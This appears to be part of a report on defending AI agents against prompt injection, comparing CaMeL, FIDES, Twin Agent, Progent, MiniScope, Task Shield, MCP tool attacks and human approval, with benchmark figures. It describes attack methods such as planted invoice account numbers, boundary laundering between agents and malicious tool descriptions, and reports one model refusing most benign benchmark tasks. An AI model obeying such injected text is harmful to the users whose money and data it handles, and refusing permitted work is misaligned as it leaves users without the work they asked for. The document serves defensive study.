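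The false account number is harder to guard against. FIDES treats the decision to pay as trusted because it follows from the user's request, but it labels the account number U (untrusted) because the number came from the PDF. The integrity rule therefore blocks the payment.

The policy also blocks payment of genuine invoices, because the label records only where the number came from, and a real supplier's PDF comes from outside too. If the company relaxed the policy to require only that the choice of tool be trusted, the assistant could pay genuine invoices again, but it would also pay fraudulent ones.

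The assistant can still do part of the work under the strict rule. It can take the account number and the amount from two trusted sources, the supplier's record and the purchase order respectively. It can then ask the quarantined model whether the PDF agrees with them and read only its yes-or-no answer. A malicious PDF might cause a false "yes", but the money would still go to the account on record.

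The assistant could no longer pay a new supplier's first invoice, a bill without a purchase order, or a supplier who really had changed banks. A person would have to check those cases. Invoice fraud often exploits the same exceptions, so this restriction is probably reasonable for payments. It would be harder to accept in an assistant whose main job was to follow instructions in incoming documents.

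These defences depend on correct labels. If an employee copies bank details from a fraudulent email into the supplier record, the system will treat the false number as trusted. Stanley and colleagues criticise CaMeL and FIDES for relying on such labels and on a trustworthy user prompt. In Anthropic's exercise with the emailed prompt, the employee typed the attacker's text, so it would have counted as trusted from the start.

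### AgentDojo and the cost in completed tasks

Most measurements of these designs use AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated workplace for agents with 97 user tasks covering office work, Slack, travel and banking. In one banking task, the agent has to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one of the attacker's goals is to make the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

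Each area has a state, such as the contents of an inbox or the balance of an account, which the agent's tools read and change. The benchmark inserts the attacker's text in places a stranger could plausibly control, such as the body of an email. It pairs every user task with every attack goal in the same area. The first version had 629 pairs, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that there are now over 900.

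Besides the attack success rate, AgentDojo reports two kinds of utility. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

Fixed code calculates all three by inspecting the final state, for instance to check whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

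Costa and colleagues tested an ordinary agent and FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed when there was no attack, and the number of successful attacks after Costa and colleagues removed cases the benchmark had misjudged.

| | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
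| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |

FIDES relies on its checks to stop attacks. When Costa and colleagues switched them off, 21 attacks succeeded, because the agent could then open an untrusted variable and act on its contents.

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes about 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. A company considering FIDES would probably compare it with an agent that has no checks. With the four areas weighted equally, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, much lower than the 84% completed by the agent without checks.

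Some of this loss came from the model's mistakes. GPT-4o often mixed up variable names or failed to use its option to query the quarantined model. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%. With the checks off, FIDES with o1 was only 6.3% behind an ordinary agent.

The policy itself causes the remaining loss, so a better model cannot remove it. Costa and colleagues found that in 44% of the banking tasks the right actions depend on what the agent reads. Several of these tasks require the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a transfer, and the check blocks such actions by design.

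The way data was labelled in the test also favoured FIDES. AgentDojo comes without labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company cannot know which fields future attacks will use, so it would have to mark more data as untrusted and have its agent complete fewer tasks, or accept that some attacks might arrive through data it had marked as trusted.

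### Short hints between two agents

Twin Agent, by Hu and colleagues, gives up the strict guarantee in order to complete more tasks. It has two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads everything, including untrusted text, but cannot take privileged actions. The Safe Agent takes the actions and cannot read the untrusted text. At each step:

1. The Explore Agent looks at the untrusted material and at what the Safe Agent has done so far.
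2. It may write a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the setup, with whatever the Safe Agent needs for its next decision.
3. The harness cuts off or blocks a hint that is too long, and a detector blocks one that looks like an injection.
4. The Safe Agent reads the hint, along with a reminder that it is untrusted, and chooses the next action.

Hints can be short because the Explore Agent already has the Safe Agent's information and has to supply only what is missing. In a coding task, the hint might name the function a bug report is about. Hu and colleagues assume that short injections rarely work on the newest models, since the attacks they observed on such models tended to need long texts.

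They tested the design on AgentDojo and on 232 software bugs whose reports contained an injection.

| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two models, no communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
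| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

Twin Agent kept the undefended agent's overall utility in both tests, although utility on AgentDojo's Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CaMeL, because Hu and colleagues gave it three attempts at writing a program instead of the usual ten to save computing time. They note that the original CaMeL paper reported about 35%, but Twin Agent's lead is large even against that figure. The design with no communication is a weak comparison, since its acting model could not learn what the bug was.

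Hu and colleagues also built an adaptive attack for the software test. They first searched for short hints that might persuade the Safe Agent to do harm, then planted text instructing the Explore Agent to copy one word for word. The Explore Agent did so every time. At least one malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of the 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 cases, or 4.7% of the total. When Hu and colleagues ran those 11 cases five more times each, none of the attacks worked.

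Those reruns show that the failures were partly random, but a random failure can still delete a user's files. Hu and colleagues call the design "secure-by-design" but acknowledge that it has no formal guarantees and that stronger attacks might defeat it. Its security depends on which attacks the Safe Agent's model can resist, whereas a label check gives the same result whatever the attacker writes. Results on AgentDojo's fixed attacks are therefore weaker evidence about Twin Agent's security than about CaMeL's.

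A length limit would also fail to protect the invoice assistant, since a false account number fits into 100 characters. In Hu and colleagues' tests, longer hints made the Safe Agent more useful but easier to attack. With hints of up to 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended coding agent.

### When a sub-agent's output gains trust

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. An orchestrator receives the user's request and calls specialised sub-agents the same way it calls tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such a system can be insecure even if every agent runs CaMeL.

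In the demonstration, a user asked the system to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The orchestrator first requested the applicants' details from a database agent. One database entry contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. Neither agent's privileged model saw this text, so both agents followed their programs correctly. The orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into a message for the notification agent, such as "send this summary to Julie".

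The notification agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request, so its privileged model processed the planted instruction as trusted text and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another.

They also proved that in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence another agent's plan. The proof assumes only that agents can return tool results and use them in later calls, as nearly all useful agents can. Ling and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their survey, finding that current defences combine poorly and that attacks spreading between agents are a growing concern.

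The remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels: one for the instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and one for data, passed as variables hidden from that model. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and each variable keeps its tags when it passes to the next agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to this setting by dividing its tools among two to four sub-agents per area. They ran 949 attacked cases for each model and defence. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, followed by the attack success rate.

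| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% / 1.5% | 84.4% / 0% | 84.4% / 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% | 66.0% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% / 36.1% | 38.1% / 0.5% | 24.7% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% / 24.6% | 42.3% / 0.4% | 26.8% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% / 2.1% | 13.4% / 0% | 7.2% / 0% |

Fable 5's completion figures cover only 45 of the 97 tasks. It refused the other 52 even though they contained no attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection.

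When each agent ran its own CaMeL, every attack that succeeded was a case of boundary laundering. There were only about nine, so multi-CaMeL's measured benefit over ordinary CaMeL is tiny. The argument for multi-CaMeL depends on the proof and on the risk of attackers deliberately targeting this weakness, which AgentDojo's attacks don't do.

The better models lost much less utility, which suggests that CaMeL will become more practical as models improve, but the trend is uneven. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.9% under multi-CaMeL, while GPT-5.5 fell only from 87.5% to 79.5%.

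Multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's utility on the AgentDojo tasks by about 20 percentage points and prevented no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the model is immune, since adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large public contest. Still, a company using a strong model for low-risk work could reasonably decide that the guarantee isn't worth losing almost a quarter of the tasks the model would otherwise complete.

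Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had committed to a program too early. In one recurring failure, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The parent's program continued without detecting the change, whereas an ordinary agent could have read the answer and rejected it.

These tests used CaMeL without any security policies, so they measured only whether attackers could change the agents' plans. A false account number inside a legitimate payment would have gone through. The guarantee also applies only to agents arranged in a tree, where each sub-agent has one parent. It does not yet cover agents that communicate as peers or share a message queue.

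### What fully specified tasks leave out

Wang and colleagues criticise fully specified benchmark tasks, which make designs that keep untrusted text away from the planner look more capable than they are. Of the 41 published defences they classified, 34 either could not handle tasks that depend on what the agent reads or needed a person's help with them. They place CaMeL among the 34 and FIDES among the seven exceptions, although Costa and colleagues' banking results show that FIDES often has to refuse too.

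The criticism is fair but applies only partly to AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues found that some of its tasks depend on what the agent reads, particularly in banking and Slack, the two areas where label checks reduced an ordinary agent's performance the most.

Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, AgentPI, has five types of task that they class as dependent on context, each with a matching attack:

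- The agent has to call a tool that the user named, and the attack makes it call an unauthorised one instead.
- It copies a detail such as an account number into a tool call, and the attack replaces the detail.
- It follows an if-then instruction, and the attack fakes the condition.
- It makes a calculation, such as finding the lowest price, and the attack corrupts the reasoning.
- It follows instructions in a document at the user's request, and the attack adds a harmful one.

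They ran eight defences on AgentPI with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table shows the time and input tokens each needed relative to an undefended agent.

| Defence | What it does | Time | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 105% | 107% |
| Delimiters | Marks untrusted text | 94% | 97% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords text | 97% | 101% |
| Instruction defence | Adds a warning to the prompt | 95% | 103% |
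| Tool filter | Removes tools the task should not need | 84% | 77% |
| Task Shield | Has a model check that actions serve the user's task | 311% | 178% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request | 192% | 213% |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against a policy | 79% | 104% |

The first four defences, which changed only the text, were fast and barely reduced the agent's utility, but gave little protection. Progent and MELON nearly eliminated attacks that required an unauthorised tool or abused the user's permission to follow a document. They did little against attacks that replaced a detail, faked a condition or corrupted the agent's reasoning, because the resulting tool call looks like the one the user wanted. The invoice with a false account number is one such attack.

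Progent was faster than no defence only because it refused so much, completing fewer than 30% of the legitimate tasks. Task Shield refused less often but took three times as long because it consults another model about the agent's actions.

Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that trustworthiness, utility and speed conflict. They define trustworthiness as security together with a clear explanation of why the defence allowed or blocked an action. A text marker is quick but unreliable, a second model is slow and can itself make mistakes, and a strict rule is quick and easy to explain but blocks useful work.

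The test did not include CaMeL or FIDES, and a newer model might do better with any of the eight. Other researchers have begun building similar tests. AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) uses to evaluate its defence, has longer shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks in which the agent should follow some third-party instructions because they are helpful.

Stronger models will probably complete more of the tasks that CaMeL and FIDES fail because of poor planning. A stronger model cannot help when the user wants an untrusted document to decide what the agent does, because both systems are designed to prevent that. For those tasks, the operator has to restrict which tools the agent can use or have a person approve its actions.

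## Limiting tools and permissions

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns security teams that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. For example, a key to a company's payment service doesn't determine which payments an invoice assistant should make.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which developers need to apply least privilege: the tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the arguments in the call, how much of the result the model receives, and how much authority a sub-agent gets. Common software often covers only the first level. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent has but don't, by default, authorise individual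 calls. With those defaults, an assistant with a single payment tool could use it to pay anyone any amount.

### How a policy engine checks a tool call

A policy engine is ordinary software that sits between the agent and its tools. A tool call has a name and labelled arguments, so the engine can compare it with rules without having to interpret free text. When the invoice assistant tries to make a payment, the check goes roughly like this:

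1. The engine reads the tool's name and finds the rules for that tool.
2. It compares the arguments, such as the amount and the account number, with the conditions in those rules.
3. Some engines also look at the current state, such as what the agent has already done.
4. The engine allows the call, refuses it or sends it to a person for approval.
5. If the engine refuses, the agent usually gets an error message and can try something else.

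In plain language, a rule for the invoice assistant might be:

> Allow a payment if the account number matches the supplier's record and the amount matches an unpaid purchase order. If the supplier is new, or the account number differs from the record, ask the finance manager. Refuse every other payment.

Under this rule, a false account number in a PDF would prompt a question to the manager. If the supplier sent a reminder and the assistant tried to pay twice, the engine would refuse the second payment because the purchase order would already be paid. The rule also lets genuine invoices through more easily than information-flow labels do, because it compares the account number with the record, regardless of where the number came from. However, it depends on the supplier records being accurate.

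### Progent: rules that change with the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy engine whose rules have four parts: whether the rule allows or forbids a call, the name of a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback for blocked calls. Conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, or match a text pattern. Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. The fallback can end the session or ask the user, but normally it sends the agent a message with the reason the call failed and a reminder of the user's task.

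Few rules suit every task, so a language model writes a new policy for each request and updates it as the agent works. Suppose a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a certain email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request to post a summary of recent mail to Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to messages sent to that name.

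To propose such updates, the model has to read tool results, which may contain an injection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned in March that hostile text could cause Progent's updates to loosen its restrictions. The May 2026 version of Progent guards against this by comparing the old and new policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

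*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one would block. If the new policy does, the update counts as an expansion and needs approval, whatever the model has read. Adding the Slack tools or permission to email the inbox's contents to a stranger is an expansion, but limiting Slack messages to one recipient is not.

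Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents:

| Test | Setup | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No defence | 39.9% |
| | Model writes the first policy, no updates | 2.5% |
| | Model also updates it, all expansions approved | 1.0% |
| | A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |
| ASB | No defence | 70.3% |
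| | Model writes and updates the policy, all expansions approved | 3.9% |
| | People write the rules | 0% |

Utility stayed close to that of the undefended agent on both benchmarks. In the main tests, the software automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The low attack success rates of 1.0% and 3.9% therefore came from the model writing good policies, not from the guarantee about expansions. Injections aimed at the policy-writing model raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval.

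On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have had few decisions to make. But Shi and colleagues had allowed all non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start, which probably kept that share low.

Progent did much worse in the tests by Wang and colleagues, where it rarely stopped attacks that replaced a detail such as an account number. Part of the reason is that policy changes that narrow permissions take effect without approval. If the first policy allows a payment to any account, and the model then reads the false number in the PDF, it can limit payments to that number without approval. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. They excluded two AgentDojo attacks of this kind, which steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel.

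### AgentSpec: rules with a trigger

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules that each have a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user before the money moves. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a prepared action or make the model reconsider.

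The check is a small program that can examine the user's request and everything the agent has done so far, so it can test a condition such as "this purchase order is still unpaid". Progent's conditions concern only the arguments of the call.

The two systems also differ when no rule applies. AgentSpec lets the action proceed, even if it is a danger nobody anticipated. Progent blocks it, which stops the task if the rule writers overlooked an action it legitimately needs. Blocking by default is safer for payments, but it would be a nuisance for an agent that mostly reads files.

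Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec by giving agents risky instructions, so their results concern misuse and mistakes more than prompt injection. With hand-written rules, a household robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks, which covered ten categories and included pouring water on a laptop. It completed 54.3% of safe tasks, compared with 58.6% without the rules. AgentSpec rules also prevented traffic violations in all eight self-driving car scenarios.

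AgentSpec flagged 333 of the 422 programs that a coding agent tried to run. Of the 89 it missed, 58 came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. Without those 58, the detection rate is about 91%. The researchers reviewed the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so a real user would have faced some needless questions. Evaluating a rule took a few milliseconds, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical coding task.

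### Rules written by people and by models

Wang, Poskitt and Sun also had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write the rules.

| Agent | Risky cases caught by hand-written rules | By o1's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | About 91% | 87.3% |
| Household robot | 100% | 95.6% |
| Self-driving car | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The comparison is approximate because o1 received a tenth of the coding and robot cases as examples, and the test used the rest. The robot figure is also uncertain because the paper reports the same number for the rules' precision, which is a different measure.

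Some of o1's rules were too broad, such as one meant to prevent dangerous spills that banned all pouring, even to water a plant. Others were too narrow, such as one that protected only the configuration files named in the examples. The collision-avoidance rule made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, while the hand-written version adjusted the car's following distance.

People wrote better rules here, but they had detailed descriptions of the risks in advance. They needed only 25 rules for 750 coding scenarios. A company with hundreds of tools and constantly changing tasks would need many more. Hand-written rules can also contain errors, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* points out.

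Progent lets a company combine its own fixed general rules with rules the model writes for a particular task, and the model's rules cannot override the company's. For the invoice assistant, a person should probably write the payment rule, because a mistake is expensive and the rule rarely changes. The model could write the rules for searching the mailbox, because what the assistant needs varies with each request.

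### Finding the smallest set of permissions

Before an agent can call a service such as Gmail, the user has to grant it access. Services offer this access through OAuth scopes, each of which covers a group of operations rather than a single one. The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). But scopes overlap, and their names can be misleading. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

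*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) turns the choice into a calculation. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it wants to make, and MiniScope finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. If *x*ₛ is 1 when the user grants scope *s* and 0 otherwise, MiniScope minimises

Σₛ cost(*s*) · *x*ₛ

on the condition that at least one granted scope covers each call in the plan.

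Suppose a plan has two calls. Scope A covers the first and allows two operations in total, scope B covers the second and allows four, and scope C covers both and allows five. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately gives A and B, which together allow six operations. MiniScope instead picks C, which allows five.

MiniScope then asks the user to grant any missing scopes, either once, for the session, or permanently. It checks every later call against what the user granted and adds the real credentials itself, so the agent never holds them.

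Zhu and colleagues also had language models choose the scopes. Commercial models from 2025 found the best answer in 70–83% of cases and open-weight models in 20–34%. When the commercial models were wrong, they mostly granted too much access. The test used MiniScope's own answer as the best one, so MiniScope could not score lower than the models, but it does have the advantage that its calculation gives the same result every time. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time.

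People who build agents also grant them too much access. Zhu and colleagues examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services and found six that requested more access than their functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector only offered functions for reading mail, which needed scopes covering 32 operations, but it requested scopes covering 50, including changing and deleting mail.

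However, which set of scopes is "smallest" depends on the measure used. Counting operations treats deleting a mailbox as no worse than reading a message, although developers can assign their own weights instead. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether there is always a single best answer. If two sets of scopes tie, someone still has to decide which is less dangerous.

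A more serious limitation is that the plan comes from the agent. If an injection adds a step that deletes emails, MiniScope calculates the smallest permission that allows the deletion, and the user has to notice that the request is odd. MiniScope also does not check arguments, so once a user permits the assistant to send mail, it can send mail to anyone.

In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Finer permissions would require more confirmations, so Zhu and colleagues kept theirs fairly coarse.

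### Checking whether a call serves the user's task

Another approach is to ask a language model whether each action helps with what the user requested. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) does this in three steps:

1. A model extracts the instructions from every message, including the user's requests, the agent's plans and any directives in tool results.
2. It gives each of the other instructions a score from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to each of the user's requests, and adds up the scores.
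3. If the total is zero, Task Shield treats the instruction as misaligned. It blocks a misaligned tool call and reminds the agent of the user's goals.

This approach needs no rules for individual tools, and it can catch an action that is harmless in itself but irrelevant to the task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it reduced the success rate of the strongest attack tested from 47.7% to 2.1%. The agent completed 69.8% of its tasks under this attack, up from 50.1%, because injections distracted it less often. In the banking tasks, 6.3% of attacks still succeeded. Jia and colleagues ran each task only once. They also used fixed attacks, so the results don't cover attackers who study the defence.

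The check can fail in several ways. An action passes with any score above zero, so an attacker needs only a faint connection to the user's request. If the user delegates decisions to a document, as in "complete my to-do list", every item on the list contributes to the request, including one that an attacker added. Sending money to a false account number also looks like a way to pay the invoice.

The checking model can be attacked through the tool results it reads. Google Chrome has a similar check that avoids this exposure. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic", a separate model that approves or rejects each action the browsing agent proposes. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot give it instructions directly. After repeated rejections, the agent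 can return control to the user.

This protection also deprives the critic of context. It should easily flag an email to a stranger as irrelevant to buying a T-shirt, but it would be much more likely to miss a false account number, because the evidence is in the documents it cannot read. Parker gives no figures for how often the critic makes mistakes.

### Limits on combinations and on websites

All of these checks examine one action or plan at a time. Meta's Rule of Two instead limits combinations, allowing an unsupervised agent only two of untrusted input, private access and the ability to act externally. Supervision can mean human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta gives an example of each permitted pair:

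| Agent | What it has | What the developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Web pages and the user's private data | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent cannot visit web addresses it made up |
| Research assistant | Web pages and the ability to fill in forms | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins |
| Internal coding agent | Production systems and the ability to change them | A filter admits only data from known authors |

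An agent can also change its pair of capabilities during a session. It might research a question on the open web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. An injected instruction could still be in its context, but the agent would have no way to send the files out.

The rule is blunt, but it is easy to apply at the design stage and doesn't require predicting particular attacks. Meta says the rule does not prevent an agent's own mistakes or replace least privilege, and that a design that follows it can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. For the invoice assistant, which needs all three properties, a payment rule like the one above could serve as the required validation.

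Chrome applies a related idea to websites. A browsing agent often works in a browser where the user is logged in to email, shops and a bank, and an unrestricted agent could carry data from any of them to any other. Parker describes two lists for each session, made up of origins, which roughly correspond to individual websites:

- On read-only origins, the agent can read content but cannot click or type.
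- On read-writable origins, it can do both.

The model never receives a frame, such as an advertisement, whose origin is on neither list. Before the agent visits a new site, a gating function that receives no untrusted web content checks whether the site is relevant to the task. Another check restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an address can contain stolen data. Chrome also asks the user before the agent completes a purchase, signs in with a saved password or opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks.

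The version Parker described in December 2025 tracked only the read-writable list, so that Google could see how often the limits got in users' way before tightening them. Even the full design would allow data to pass from any readable site to any writable one. The limits would do little against an attacker who had posted instructions in the reviews on a shop's site and could also read what the agent typed there. Claude Cowork had the same weakness, which let files out through an approved address.

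### Tools supplied by others

Rules about tools depend on each tool working as described. This is harder to ensure when a third party provides the tool, as with many MCP servers.

A company can inspect the code of a local MCP server, which runs on the company's own machine, and keep using the version it inspected. A remote server runs on the supplier's machine, where the supplier or an intruder can change it at any time after the company approves it. The company's software could detect a changed description by comparing it with the approved one, but it would not detect new code behind the same description.

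A tool's description can be dangerous even if the agent never calls the tool. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* that agent software inserts the names and descriptions of available tools into the system prompt. A malicious supplier can therefore put text in the part of the context that the model is supposed to trust most.

Keeping a server on a fixed version does not make the data it returns safe. A mail server that nobody has tampered with still delivers whatever strangers send, so the company has to distrust the tool's results even though it trusts the code.

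### MCP Security Bench

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark from 304 working tools on a public MCP platform and 65 ordinary tasks, such as finding national parks with hiking trails. They altered copies of these tools to make 405 malicious ones, then combined the malicious tools with six attack goals to create 2,000 test cases. The agents ran real tools, and an attack counted as successful if it changed the test environment as intended, for example by altering a sensitive file.

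The benchmark has 12 types of attack. Five use a single trick:

| Trick | Average success across ten models |
|---|---|
| The tool's description contains an unrelated instruction | 20.2% |
| The tool requests information it does not need | 76.5% |
| The tool's result pretends to be a new request from the user | 45.7% |
| The tool reports a false error and demands an action to fix it | 39.2% |
| An honest tool returns a document with a planted instruction | 20.0% |

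The other seven attack types combine tricks, including a name that resembles a trusted tool's, a description that praises the tool, and a result that redirects the agent to another tool. Across all 12 types, 40.4% of attacks succeeded on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most vulnerable model at 60.9%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least vulnerable at 19.7%.

The results behind these averages vary widely by model and type of attack. Planted documents never worked on five of the models but worked 75% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.1. False user requests and false errors almost never worked on GPT-5 (0.3% and 1.3%), but it supplied unneeded information in 98.8% of cases. A model can evidently learn to distrust instructions in tool results and still fill in the forms it is given. However, the form in Zhang and colleagues' example requires only the name of the language model, which is not very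 sensitive, and agents might be more careful with a password.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, partly because an attack often requires the agent to use tools competently. GPT-5 is a partial exception. It completed 84% of its tasks under attack, and attacks on it succeeded 37.2% of the time, which is below average. The ten models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones resist injected instructions much better in other tests. *MCPSecBench* (2025), a benchmark with 17 types of attack, found successful attacks on every part of the system it examined, across Claude, OpenAI and Cursor.

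Zhang and colleagues combine security and usefulness in one score by multiplying the share of tasks completed under attack by the share of attacks that fail. They tested one defence, a classifier called MCIP designed to detect risky tool use. It reduced attack success from 40.4% to 28.7%, but also reduced task completion from 56.5% to 48.9%. The combined score rose only from 33.7% to 34.9% on average, and for GPT-5 it fell from 53.0% to 46.7%.

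One reason is that the classifier blocked whole calls when only one field was suspicious. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the unneeded information and letting the rest of the call proceed. A policy engine could do something similar with a rule listing the fields each tool may receive. But someone has to know which fields a tool needs, and the obvious source is the supplier's description. The model that writes Progent's policies also relies on these descriptions, and most of its failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

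## Human approval, automatic review and stopping an agent

Several of the defences above leave the final decision to a person. A policy engine refers a doubtful payment to the finance manager, and MiniScope asks the user to grant a missing permission. These requests help only if the person reads them and understands what approval would allow.

### Approving steps, approving plans and interrupting

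With step approval, the harness shows the user each action that could change something and waits for an answer before running it. Claude Code's Manual mode works this way.

With plan approval, the agent explores without changing anything and then writes a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a Claude Code user can edit the plan, ask for changes, or accept it and choose how closely to supervise the work that follows. With interruption, the agent works without requesting approval, and the user stops it if something looks wrong.

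With step approval, the invoice assistant would ask the user before each payment. With plan approval, the user would accept "find this morning's invoice, compare it with the purchase order and pay it" before anyone had looked at the account number. To stop the payment by interrupting the assistant, the user would have to act in the moments before the payment tool ran.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users may also reject a safe plan simply because they prefer another approach. But users review one plan per task, written in ordinary language, whereas a developer may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, often in the middle of other work.

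The ways users avoid the prompts are better evidence of approval fatigue. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. As of June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered any Python program, which is nearly the same as approving everything.

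Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the moment the agent starts until it stops.)

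Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the most common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow or doing too much.

Interrupting an agent also requires somebody to be watching it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found that it had worked until 5 a.m. Anthropic acknowledges that users must be technical and attentive enough to notice when an agent is going off track, and that this gets harder as commands grow more ambitious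 and people run several agents at once.

An agent can also stop itself to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. It is not known whether it stopped at the right moments.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode has a second model approve actions in place of the user. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in this mode, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that from version 2.1.283 this applies to every plan. Anthropic described the original design, and its documentation covers later changes. An action goes through these stages:

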